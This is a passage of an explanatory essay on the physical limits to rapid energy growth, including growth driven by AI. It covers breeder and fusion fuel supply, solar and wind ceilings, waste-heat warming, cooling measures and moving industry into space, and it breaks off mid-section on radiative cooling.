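A 1 GW breeder ties up about 5 tonnes of plutonium and consumes about 1 tonne a year. France's Phénix reactor achieved a breeding ratio of about 1.16, at which the plutonium supply would grow 3 percent a year and double in 22 years. A ratio of 1.4, near the upper end of what designers have proposed, would cut the doubling time to nine years. Doubling every year would take a ratio of about 4.5, which is impossible. Splitting a plutonium atom releases about three neutrons, and one of them has to split the next atom, so the ratio can't go much above 2. Faster reprocessing would reduce the amount of plutonium tied up, but probably not enough to allow yearly doubling.

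A breeder fleet could grow faster than this for a while if companies started the reactors on mined uranium-235. Identified deposits contain about 76,000 tonnes of it, enough to start at most 15 TW of breeders, or about five doublings of today's nuclear capacity. After that, growth would depend on breeding or on uranium from seawater.

Few breeder reactors exist. Russia runs two large ones and is building a 300 MW fast reactor, the type used for breeding. Of the reactors now under construction worldwide, only India's prototype breeder has taken more than ten years without a pause, according to the World Nuclear Association.

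### Fusion

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The easiest reaction combines two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at over 100 million degrees. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse, and it has since reached 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot.

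No fusion plant supplies electricity yet. ITER, an international project in France that confines the fuel with magnets, plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039. Private companies have set earlier dates. At the start of 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems aimed to switch on its much smaller SPARC machine in Massachusetts in 2027 and open a power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Another American company, Helion, has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Fusion projects have usually run late, so these dates are probably optimistic.

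#### Tritium and deuterium

Tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, so hardly any exists in nature. The world's civilian stock is around 25 to 30 kg, mostly a by-product of Canadian fission reactors. A 1 GW fusion plant would burn about 140 kg a year, so it would have to make its own. To do this, it would surround the hot fuel with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, but some neutrons escape, so the blanket also needs beryllium or lead to multiply the neutrons. Nobody has tested a complete blanket in a working reactor.

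If blankets work, fusion plants could multiply their fuel much faster than breeders do, because each plant holds only a few kilograms of tritium. The breeder formula gives a doubling time of six months for a plant with 5 kg of tritium and a 5 percent surplus, and two and a half years for one with 10 kg and a 2 percent surplus. A small improvement in the blanket therefore determines whether tritium would prevent yearly doubling. The present stock would start only a few plants, though later ones could also make their first tritium by running on deuterium alone.

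Plants of this kind would consume lithium as well as deuterium. Known lithium resources on land would meet the world's present energy use for about 3,400 years, and the lithium in seawater would meet it for about 2,000 times as long.

A reactor that ran on deuterium alone wouldn't need lithium, but it would have to be much hotter or confine its fuel much better. A cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium. If a reactor burned all of it, along with the tritium and helium-3 that the reactions produce, it would release as much energy as about 2,000 barrels of oil, so Nachtrieb and Smith find enough for 25 billion years of present use. Waste heat would force an economy that doubled every year to stop growing long before it used up the deuterium.

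Fusion plants would probably be slow to build. A magnetic fusion machine needs large superconducting magnets, a vacuum vessel and remote-controlled equipment to replace parts that neutrons have damaged and made radioactive. Binder expects longer construction delays for fusion than for fission. ITER's builders broke ground in 2010 and will have worked for 29 years before it burns its intended fuel, though it is an extreme case because 33 countries share the work and each makes some of the parts.

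## Sunlight as a ceiling on energy use on Earth

The Earth intercepts about 8,650 times as much energy from the Sun as people now use. This supply arrives at a fixed rate, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would need all of it in about 13 years, even if it wasted none. The practical limit is lower because solar panels waste most of the light they receive, and much sunlight never reaches a place where panels could be installed.

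### From the top of the atmosphere to the ground

Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight, but its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average over day, night and all latitudes is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds and air reflect 77 of those watts and the ground and sea reflect another 23, according to doc.surf's *Earth's energy budget*. The air absorbs about 80. Land and sea receive almost the same average, so each one's share of the sunlight is roughly proportional to its area.

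| Stage | Average (watts per square metre) | Total (PW) | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the top of the atmosphere | 340 | 173 | 8,650 |
| Reflected by clouds and air | 77 | 39 | 2,000 |
| Absorbed by air | 80 | 41 | 2,000 |
| Reaches the surface | 183 | 93 | 4,700 |
| Part that falls on the sea | 183 | 66 | 3,300 |
| Part that falls on land | 183 | 27 | 1,400 |

The Earth's surface receives 93 PW of sunlight. It reflects about 12 PW of this, but panels can catch that light first, so all 93 PW is available to collectors on land and at sea.

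### What a solar cell can convert

A solar cell is made of a semiconductor, a material whose electrons need a minimum amount of energy (the band gap) before they can carry a current. Light arrives in packets called photons. Photons with less energy than the band gap pass straight through, and those with more lose the surplus as heat. In silicon, about a fifth of the energy in sunlight passes through and about a third is lost as surplus heat. A smaller band gap would catch more photons but get less voltage from each. The best band gap converts about 33 percent of the energy in sunlight, which is called the Shockley–Queisser limit. The limit for silicon is about 29 percent.

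A tandem cell gets past this by stacking two materials. The top layer has a large band gap and converts high-energy photons at a high voltage, while the lower layer absorbs light that passes through. The theoretical limit for two layers is about 46 percent. By mid-2025, cells with perovskite on top of silicon had reached 34.85 percent and cells with two perovskite layers 30.1 percent, according to *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026). An infinite number of layers could convert about 69 percent of ordinary sunlight. Concentrating the light with lenses would raise that limit to 87 percent, but the lenses work only under clear skies.

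Binder's figure of 40 watts per square metre for his plastic film is based on a sunny site, which receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre averaged over day and night. At 25 percent efficiency the film would produce 50 watts, but dust, heat, wiring and changes in the colour of the light would reduce that by about a fifth. A site in northern Germany receives only about 120 watts per square metre, so the same film would deliver 24.

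Better cells can't raise these figures very far. With the same losses, a perfect two-layer cell would deliver about 74 watts per square metre at the sunny site, and a perfect cell with infinitely many layers about 110. These outputs are 0.9 and 1.5 doublings above that of Binder's film, respectively.

### Why published ceilings differ

Published estimates of how much solar energy people could collect on Earth range from roughly what they use now to more than 8,000 times as much.

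| Estimate | Power | Multiple of present use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 173 PW | 8,650 | 13.1 |
| Forethought | 60 PW | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Binder | 6 PW | 300 | 8.2 |
| Hein and Rudelle, upper figure | 0.11 PW | 6 | 2.5 |
| Hein and Rudelle, lower figure | 0.02 PW | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Nachtrieb and Smith count all the sunlight that the planet intercepts and assume that people convert all of it, deliberately ignoring the Shockley–Queisser limit. Their figure is therefore an upper bound that no technology could reach. In their simulation, AI's energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100.

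Binder's 6 PW corresponds to 40 watts per square metre over 150 million square kilometres, which is all the land on Earth, including Antarctica. Four assumptions account for almost all of the difference between this figure and the 173 PW of sunlight that Earth intercepts. Only 54 percent of the intercepted light reaches the surface (a loss of 0.9 doublings), 29 percent of that falls on land (1.8 doublings), the film converts a quarter of it (2 doublings), and dust and other losses take a fifth of the output (0.3 doublings). Together they leave about 5.5 PW. Binder gets slightly more because he applies the yield of a sunny site to all land.

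Storing power for the night would lower the figure again, because batteries waste energy. Binder's design needs about 35 percent more panels to make up for the loss. Fully covered land would then deliver about 4.4 PW around the clock, or 7.8 doublings. But most of the 20 TW people use today comes from fuel, and replacing that fuel with electricity might save enough energy for about one extra doubling.

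The figure of 3,000 comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note on how much AI could grow. Multiplying all the energy people use by 3,000 gives 60 PW, or 64 percent of the sunlight that reaches land and sea. Producing that much would take nearly perfect many-layered solar cells over the whole planet, so the figure seems too high by a factor of at least three. But the note's calculation starts from AI's share of the world's electricity. If 3,000 is instead a multiple of today's electricity supply, the total is about 11 PW, which 40-percent-efficient solar cells could produce on land alone.

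The lowest estimates exclude land that people want for other uses. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a range of 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year for solar, wind, hydropower and biomass together, taken from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. At 40 watts per square metre, panels on about 2 percent of the world's land could supply the upper figure. The range is a reasonable guide to how much land people would give up at today's energy prices, but they would probably give up more if they badly needed energy.

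If energy use doubles every year, it reaches Binder's ceiling only five years before Nachtrieb and Smith's. At 3 percent growth a year, the gap is more than a century (190 years compared with about 300).

### Wind, water, plants and underground heat

Wind, rivers, waves and plants all get their energy from sunlight, but they capture very little of it. For wind, Kleidon (2020), in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere*, explains why with a simple model that treats the atmosphere as a heat engine. The tropical half of the Earth absorbs 306 watts per square metre of sunlight and the other half 177. Winds carry an amount of heat J from the warm half to the cold half, which cools one and warms the other. In the model, the temperature difference between them is

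ΔT = (306 − 177 − 2J) / 2.17

A heat engine can turn at most a fraction ΔT/T of the heat passing through it into motion, where ΔT is the temperature difference between its warm and cold sides and T is the temperature of the warm side in kelvin. For the winds, the power is therefore roughly proportional to J × (129 − 2J), where J is the heat they carry. Carrying more heat supplies more energy to the engine but reduces the temperature difference that drives the winds. Power peaks when J is about 32 watts per square metre, which leaves a difference of 30°C and lets about a tenth of the heat become motion. Averaged over the whole planet, the model's maximum power is 1.6 watts per square metre, fairly close to the observed 2.1 to 2.5.

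Turbines could collect only about a quarter of this energy, because each one slows the wind for the others. A single turbine can take up to 59 percent of the energy in the air passing through it, but only because fresh wind keeps arriving from the sides. In a wind farm more than about 100 km across, most of the energy has to come down from the air above, which supplies it slowly. Kleidon puts the large-scale limit at 0.5 watts per square metre. Over the whole planet, including the oceans, that is about 250 TW, or 13 times what we use now. Wind could therefore support three or four doublings of present energy use at most, and far fewer if turbines stayed on land and in shallow water.

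Plants use sunlight directly, as solar cells do, but they also need water and nutrients, and they use up about half of what they make. All the world's photosynthesis stores chemical energy at a rate of about 220 TW, according to *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (Kleidon, 2020). Power stations that burned all new plant and algal growth at 60 percent efficiency would produce about 130 TW, less than seven times present energy use, and would leave nothing for people or animals to eat.

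Water could supply much less power. The world's rivers release about 5 TW as they run down to the sea, and waves bring 2 to 3 TW to the coasts. These flows are small because sunlight drives them through several steps that waste much of its energy.

Tides and geothermal heat don't come from sunlight, but they are small too. The Moon and Sun put about 4 TW into the tides. Heat flows out of the Earth's interior at 47 TW, or 0.03 percent of the incoming sunlight, according to *Earth's energy budget*. Most of it emerges too cool to run a power station efficiently, so even an optimistic conversion rate of 15 percent would give 7 TW. Hot rock also holds a much larger stock of heat, which power stations could extract faster than it is replaced. Using this stored heat is more like using nuclear fuel than sunlight, because it brings extra heat to the surface.

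### How much land panels would need

At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's 20 TW would take half a million square kilometres of panels. Kleidon calculates a similar area, 400,000 square kilometres for 18 TW, and compares it with the world's 19 million square kilometres of barren land. The table continues the calculation but leaves out storage losses and the gaps between panels, which at least double the area of present-day solar farms.

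| Doublings of energy use | Power | Panel area (million km²) | Share of all land | Similar area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.5 | 0.3% | Spain |
| 3 | 160 TW | 4 | 3% | Nearly half of the Sahara |
| 5 | 640 TW | 16 | 11% | Most barren land, or all cropland |
| 7 | 2.6 PW | 64 | 43% | More than all cropland and pasture |
| 8 | 5.1 PW | 128 | 86% | Nearly all land outside Antarctica |

Barren land would hold enough solar panels for about five doublings of energy use. After that, panels would compete with farms and forests, and an economy that doubled every year would need nearly all the remaining land within three years.

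Food production might adapt to the loss of sunlight. The bodies of 7.7 billion people use about 0.8 TW, and Kleidon estimates that feeding them takes about 8 TW of plant growth. If factories could make food from electricity, perhaps by growing microbes on hydrogen, feeding everyone would take 16 TW even at 5 percent efficiency. That is a lot of power today, but it would be 0.3 percent of 5 PW. Wild ecosystems have no such alternative, because panels covering a forest would take the light that everything in it lives on. Keeping half of the world's land for nature would therefore allow one fewer doubling of energy use.

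### Desert solar farms and rainfall

Very large solar farms could also change the weather, even in deserts. Bright sand reflects about 35 percent of sunlight. A panel that reflects 10 percent and turns 15 percent into electricity leaves 75 percent as heat, compared with 65 percent for the sand. The extra heat warms the air, which rises and can draw in moist air from the sea.

In 2018 Yan Li and colleagues used a climate model to simulate covering the Sahara with wind and solar farms. In the model, the farms together more than doubled the desert's rainfall, with the largest increases in the Sahel, the dry belt along its southern edge. Plants then spread and darkened the ground further, which brought more rain. Similar farms in other deserts had little effect.

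The extra rain might come with less rain in another region. Zhengyao Lu and colleagues (2021) modelled solar farms on part of the Sahara and included the oceans' response. Covering a fifth of the desert warmed it by about 1.5°C, and covering half by about 2.5°C. Tropical rain belts shifted, and the Amazon became drier. A fifth of the Sahara is only about 1.8 million square kilometres, enough for 72 TW at Binder's yield. Solar power could therefore start to affect rainfall on another continent before energy use has doubled twice.

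That result depends on the panels' efficiency and location. In a 2016 study by Aixue Hu and colleagues, panels cooled the deserts because much of the energy left as electricity and turned into heat in distant cities. A panel that converts 25 percent of sunlight to electricity and reflects 10 percent leaves as much heat behind as the sand did, so better panels could remove most of the local warming. Spreading the farms over many deserts should also help. These results come from a few climate models, and nobody has built a solar farm large enough to check them. Whether dark panels would warm the planet as a whole is a separate question.

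### Panels at sea

The sea receives more than twice as much sunlight as the land. Covering all of it with Binder's film would add about 13 PW, for a total of nearly 19 PW, or ten doublings. Floating panels already work on reservoirs and in some sheltered coastal waters. In the open ocean they would have to survive storms and salt, and most would be thousands of kilometres from any customer unless floating factories were built beside them.

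The damage would also be much greater than in a desert. Marine algae fix about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, almost exactly as much as land plants, according to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, and nearly all life in the sea depends on these algae. Panels could also reduce evaporation from the sea, which supplies much of the rain on land. The sea absorbs about 170 watts of sunlight per square metre, and some 100 of these go into evaporating water. Panels over a few percent of the ocean might do little harm if well spread out, but they would add only 0.1 to 0.2 of a doubling to what the land could provide.

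## Waste heat and the temperature of the Earth

Nuclear power needs little land, so an economy with no room left for solar panels could try to keep growing on fission or fusion. The Earth would then have to radiate the extra heat into space. Waste heat is a small problem at present. The 20 TW that people use is 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases they have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, as Balbi and Lingam (2025) note in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. After six doublings of energy use, waste heat would about equal the heat those gases trap now.

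### Why used energy ends as heat

A power station that burns fuel usually turns at least half of the energy into heat immediately. The rest does useful work before it also becomes heat. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, walls absorb the light from a lamp, and a computer chip converts practically all its electricity into heat. Metals such as aluminium store a few percent of the energy as chemical energy until they corrode. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat all the energy people use as heat.

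Space is nearly empty, so no air or water carries heat away from the Earth. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating infrared light, which it does at roughly 100 PW according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025). A hotter body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin (units the same size as degrees Celsius, but counted from absolute zero). A planet that receives extra heat therefore warms until it radiates the extra away.

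### The heat needed for one degree

Let S be the sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A the Earth's albedo, about 0.3. Averaged over its whole surface, the planet absorbs (1 − A) × S/4, or 238 watts per square metre. If machines add Q watts per square metre, the balance is

(1 − A) × S/4 + Q = τ × σT⁴

Here T is the surface temperature, 288 K on average, σ is the physical constant that links temperature to radiation, and τ allows for the greenhouse gases that hold some of the radiation back. A 1 percent rise in T raises T⁴ by about 4 percent. So if Q is small and nothing else changes,

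ΔT / T = Q / ((1 − A) × S)

Each watt per square metre then warms the Earth by 288/952, or 0.3 K. Warming it by 1 K takes 3.3 watts per square metre, or about 1,700 TW. That is 84 times present energy use, or 6.4 doublings.

The real number of doublings is probably lower, because warming changes τ and A. Warm air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. According to the formula, the 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases would cause 0.8 K of warming, but the planet has already warmed by about 1.4 K and hasn't finished warming. With these feedbacks, climate scientists' best estimates imply that about 1.2 watts per square metre would eventually cause 1 K of warming. Energy use would reach that level after just under five doublings.

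Balbi and Lingam also consider greater warming. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of 6 K could cause biodiversity to collapse globally, and 12 K could make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 330 K (57°C), 42 K above today's average, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would start to lose its oceans. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes feedbacks and the higher one comes from the simple balance.

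| Warming | Waste heat (watts per m²) | Years at 3 percent | Years at 30 percent | Years with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 1.2–3.3 | 114–148 | 11–15 | 5–6 |
| 6 K | 7–20 | 174–209 | 17–21 | 7.5–9 |
| 12 K | 14–42 | 197–233 | 20–23 | 8.5–10 |
| 42 K | up to 172 | up to 280 | up to 28 | up to 12 |

The last row is much too optimistic. A very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 280 to 290 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. That is about 45 to 50 watts per square metre more than the Earth radiates now. If waste heat exceeded that margin, the planet would keep warming until the oceans had boiled away. Energy use would reach this point after about ten doublings.

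The table shows when energy use would be high enough to eventually cause each amount of warming, but the ocean delays that warming. If waste heat Q grows at a steady rate r, the warming at any moment is about Q / (λ + rC), where λ is the extra heat the planet radiates for each degree of warming (1.2 watts with feedbacks) and C is the heat capacity of the upper ocean. For the top 70 metres of water and yearly doubling, rC is about 4.5, so the first degree of warming would take seven doublings instead of five, though land would warm sooner. Even if energy use stopped growing at that point, the planet would eventually warm by nearly 4 K more.

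Waste heat does have one advantage over carbon dioxide. It stops when the machines stop, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

### Estimates from Budyko to Murphy

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that in less than 200 years, heat from human energy use would rival the energy arriving from the Sun. That would take growth of about 5 percent a year, roughly the pace of the 1960s. Since 1964, energy use has grown by only about 2 percent a year. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that waste heat would limit the growth of energy use on any inhabited planet. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated in 2008 that if the energy trends of the time continued, waste heat would warm the Earth by about 10 K in 350 years.

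These estimates spread the heat evenly over the globe. In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), the climate scientist Mark Flanner placed it where people use energy and ran it through a climate model. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the US atmospheric research consortium, the world average in 2005 was 0.028 watts per square metre, but the figure was 0.39 over the mainland United States, 0.68 over western Europe and 4.2 in the Netherlands.

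Flanner found no significant continental warming from energy use at the 2005 level or the level projected for 2040. For 2100, with a world average of 0.19 watts per square metre, the model showed continental-scale warming of 0.4 to 0.9 K, while the simple formula gives less than 0.06 K. Heavily industrial regions could therefore become noticeably hotter several doublings before the planet did.

Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against these runs. For regions with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, it gives a warming of 0.36 K, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in Flanner's model. They call this good agreement, but it is a weak test of a formula for the whole planet, because winds carry heat out of a region and the formula leaves this out.

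In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses the calculation to show that growth must end, and thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades as fossil fuels decline. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) rejects even steady 1 percent growth in energy use, on statistical grounds. Both arguments rely on a past in which people did the work, so they are weak evidence about an economy run by robots.

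Murphy also puts present waste heat at about a tenth of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates. His figure is too high because he divides the heat by the area of the Earth's disc instead of its whole surface, which is four times as large. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts the fraction at 1/36.

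Nearly all of the Earth's energy imbalance comes from greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, use the whole imbalance to estimate that accumulating heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Switching off every machine on Earth would therefore barely change that date unless it also cut emissions.

### Solar panels compared with reactors

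Sunlight that the ground absorbs turns into heat anyway, so a solar panel adds heat to the planet only if it reflects less light than the ground did. In an earlier essay, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), Zhu and Zhu call solar-powered computing "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. Their claim is roughly true for panels over dark ground or water, but not over bright sand.

Suppose the ground reflects a share a of the sunlight, the panel reflects a share b, and the panel turns a share η into electricity. The heat added for each watt of electricity is

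(a − b) / η

Placing a solar panel that reflects 10 percent of sunlight on desert sand that reflects 35 percent raises the share of sunlight absorbed from 65 to 90 percent. If the panel is 25 percent efficient, it adds one watt of heat per watt of electricity. This includes the heat released when the electricity is used, because that energy comes from light the panel has absorbed. The sea reflects only about 7 percent, so the same panels there would cool the planet slightly.

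| Source of one watt of electricity | Heat added to the planet (watts) |
|---|---|
| Solar panels on desert | 1.0 |
| Solar panels on grassland (20 percent reflected) | 0.4 |
| Solar panels on forest (15 percent reflected) | 0.2 |
| Solar panels on the sea | −0.1 |
| Fission at 33 percent efficiency | 3.0 |
| Fusion at 40 percent efficiency | 2.5 |

A fission reactor releases two watts of heat at the power station for every watt of electricity, and that electricity turns into heat as well. Fusion would be only a little better, because most designs would also boil water to drive a turbine. The solar figures are about a quarter too large for the planet as a whole, because air and clouds would have blocked some of the light reflected by bright ground before it reached space.

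Balbi and Lingam's formula for solar power gives lower numbers. It assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power, and they describe the result as a lower bound. For a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light, the formula gives 0.22 watts of added heat per watt of power, and correcting for 25 percent efficiency raises that to 0.8. But the formula also uses the albedo of the whole planet, which is 30 percent mainly because of clouds. This overstates the added heat, because panels on the ground wouldn't remove the clouds, and the surface beneath them reflects only about 13 percent of the light it receives. The two simplifications therefore partly cancel out.

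Solar panels on 16 million square kilometres of barren land could deliver 640 TW, but they would add about 1.2 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. That would cause roughly 0.4 K of warming by the simple formula, or 1 K with feedbacks. Generating the same electricity from fission would cause about three times as much warming.

Solar panels covering all land would deliver about 5.5 PW. Land reflects about a quarter of the light that reaches it, partly because of the ice sheets, so panels that reflect a tenth would absorb an extra 27 watts per square metre of land. Averaged over the planet, and allowing for air and clouds, that comes to about 6 watts per square metre. The Earth would warm by 1.8 K by the simple formula, or 5 K with feedbacks. Fission reactors with the same output would cause about 9 K of warming even without feedbacks. Heat therefore limits nuclear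 power well before solar power, though covering all land with panels would still cause severe warming.

### The boiling-point limit

The most dramatic recent figure comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. In their formula, the time to reach it is k/r, where r is the growth rate and

k = ln[(P / D) × ((373 / T₀)⁴ − 1)]

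P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, D is present energy use and T₀ is the starting temperature. With k = 10.0, growth of 15 percent a year would reach the limit in 67 years.

That result depends on using the wrong temperature for T₀. The calculation treats the Earth as a body without an atmosphere, radiating exactly what it absorbs at T₀. This makes T₀ 255 K, or −18°C, the planet's apparent temperature from space. The surface is at 288 K because greenhouse gases hold back some of its radiation. Using 255 K reproduces the paper's value of 10.0, while 288 K gives 9.3 and shortens the 67 years to 62. The error hardly matters, since it amounts to about one doubling.

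Two other choices matter more. Nachtrieb and Smith assume that all human energy use grows by 15 percent a year, which is the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only they grew that fast, we would reach the limit about 40 years later.

The boiling point is also far above the temperature at which warming would do serious harm. David Rosenthal points out in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before it got that hot. If all energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the simple formula would give 1 K of warming after only 30 years.

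The two choices happen to offset each other. Data centres alone, growing by 15 percent a year from their present size, would warm the planet by 1 K after about 70 years. So 67 years is a reasonable rough estimate of the time data centres would take to cause the first degree of warming, but not of the time to boiling.

### Whether the limit is too distant to matter

People who expect explosive growth often reply that physical limits are too far away to prevent it this century. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought think energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

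Waste heat allows much less growth than that if the energy doesn't come from the Sun. A thousandfold increase in nuclear or fossil energy would add 39 watts per square metre and warm the planet by 11 K before feedbacks. A ten-thousandfold increase would add far more heat than is needed to cause runaway warming. Waste heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would cause 7 K of warming before feedbacks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore set the threshold much too high when they say the Earth would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it gets from the Sun.

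In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman names heat as one of the few things that could stop a robot economy from expanding. He suggests that people could use 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or about a million watts per person. The total would be 10 to 20 PW. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply only about half of the lower figure, and reactors producing 10 to 20 PW of heat would warm the planet by 6 to 11 K before climate feedbacks.

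Even so, the reply is correct that waste heat is no reason to doubt that explosive growth could begin. Energy use could grow by 30 percent a year for 11 to 15 years before waste heat caused 1 K of warming, and output could grow at that rate for longer if it needed less energy per unit.

But growth couldn't continue at 30 percent a year until 2100. That would mean 32 doublings, and only about ten would be enough to boil the oceans. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) similarly argues that superintelligent AI would at first loosen the limits on growth, but that faster growth could soon use up the extra room, and that waste heat would limit even an economy powered by fusion.

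### Ways to stay cool

An economy with plenty of energy could begin by removing greenhouse gases from the air. Taking out everything people have added would make room for 2.7 watts per square metre of waste heat, about 70 times the present amount, with no more warming than before industry began. This is probably the most valuable measure, but it works only once. Reducing carbon dioxide below its natural level would make more room but harm plants, which need it to grow.

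Reflecting more sunlight would also help. Raising the Earth's albedo from 30 to 31 percent would send back another 3.4 watts per square metre. Painting all built-up land white, including roofs and roads, would reflect only about 0.2 watts per square metre more, because such land covers just 0.3 percent of the planet. Solar panels offer more scope, because a coating that reflected the fifth of the Sun's energy that silicon can't use would cut the heat added by desert panels from 1 watt per watt of electricity to about 0.3.

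Aircraft could also spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, as volcanoes do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. The particles fall out within a couple of years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Particles also clump together more as their number grows, which makes each tonne less effective. If the particles could reflect 3 watts per square metre, energy use could double once or twice more. After that, the amount of reflected sunlight would have to double every year.

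Sunshades in space avoid the clumping problem. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of small spacecraft between the Earth and the Sun. Blocking 1 percent of sunlight would offset 1.2 PW of waste heat, about 60 times present energy use. But shades also take light from crops, forests and solar panels. Even blocking all sunlight would allow only about 121 PW of waste heat at today's temperature, or 12.6 doublings of present energy use, and nothing would grow without lamps. Growth beyond that would require running the machines away from Earth.

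More efficient machines produce less heat for the same work. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit, so he expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses. Even a tenfold improvement would allow only 3.3 more doublings of output without producing more heat. Computing can improve more, because chips use far more energy than physics requires. Zhu and Zhu also hope that AI will cut waste elsewhere in the economy, for example by finding better routes for ships. Such savings can't exceed the energy people use now, so a single doubling of energy use would cancel them.

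Whoever runs the machines might also accept the warming. Robots and chips can work at temperatures that would kill people and crops, although heat makes solar cells and power stations less efficient. Accepting 12 K instead of 1 K would allow three or four more doublings. A company or country that builds more reactors keeps the profit, while the heat spreads over the whole planet, so each has a reason to keep building even if all would prefer a cooler Earth. Keeping the warming to 1 K would probably require an international cap on energy use. With yearly doubling, governments would have about five years to agree on one.

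## Moving industry into space

Machines far from Earth can radiate their heat straight into space and collect sunlight that would have missed the planet. People have proposed three ways to use this, which relieve different limits.

| Proposal | Limit on sunlight | Limit on waste heat | Limit on metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect solar power in space and beam it to Earth | Relieved | Remains | Remains |
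| Run Earth-built computers or factories in orbit | Relieved | Mostly relieved | Remains |
| Build industry in space from lunar or asteroid rock | Relieved | Relieved if the products stay in space | Relieved for industry in space |

### Beaming power to Earth

A solar panel in high orbit is in full sunlight almost all the time, so it receives nearly seven times as much energy as one at a sunny site on the ground. A satellite would convert the panels' electricity into microwaves and beam them to a field of antennas, which would convert them back into electricity. In the late 1970s, NASA and the US Department of Energy studied a design in which each satellite delivered 5 GW to an oval field 10 km by 13 km. That is about 49 watts per square metre of ground, not much more than the 40 that Binder expects from his plastic film. A stronger beam would need less land but might harm people or birds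 that entered it. The design saves land mainly because the antennas let most sunlight through, so crops could grow underneath.

Solar power beamed down from satellites would still heat the Earth. If the receiving antennas lose 15 percent of what they receive, each watt they deliver adds 1.2 watts of heat, compared with 1.0 for solar panels on desert sand and 3.0 for fission. NASA estimated in 2024 that electricity from these satellites would cost at least 61 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2050, over 12 times the cost of renewable power on the ground.

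### The energy cost of a launch

An object in orbit 400 km up moves at 7.7 km a second. Giving it that speed takes 29 megajoules per kilogram and lifting it takes another 4, so the minimum is about 33. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram. These minimums are modest by industrial standards, since making a kilogram of aluminium from ore takes about 76 megajoules.

Rockets use far more energy than it takes to lift the payload alone, because they also have to lift their own fuel. The ratio of a rocket's starting mass to its final mass is e^(v/u), where v is the total change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. Reaching orbit takes a v of about 9.4 km a second, including losses to drag and gravity, and burning methane gives a u of about 3.5 km a second. A single-stage rocket would therefore start with about 15 times the mass it brought to orbit, and much of that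 final mass would be the rocket itself.

Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is testing, burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, according to *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* by the investment firm Eka (2026). If it carries the planned 100 tonnes of cargo, it uses 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo, or 15 times the minimum needed to reach low orbit.

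SpaceX hopes to build satellites that supply 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. In about eight weeks, each would generate as much energy as its launch used, so the energy needed for launches wouldn't prevent yearly doubling. But if the power used in orbit doubled every year, burning launch fuel would release heat on Earth at a rate equal to about 11 percent of that power. Moving the growth to orbit would therefore delay the heat limit by only about three doublings, or fewer if factories on Earth made the satellites.

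### Cooling in a vacuum

Like the Earth, a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a perfect radiator emits:

P = A × σT⁴

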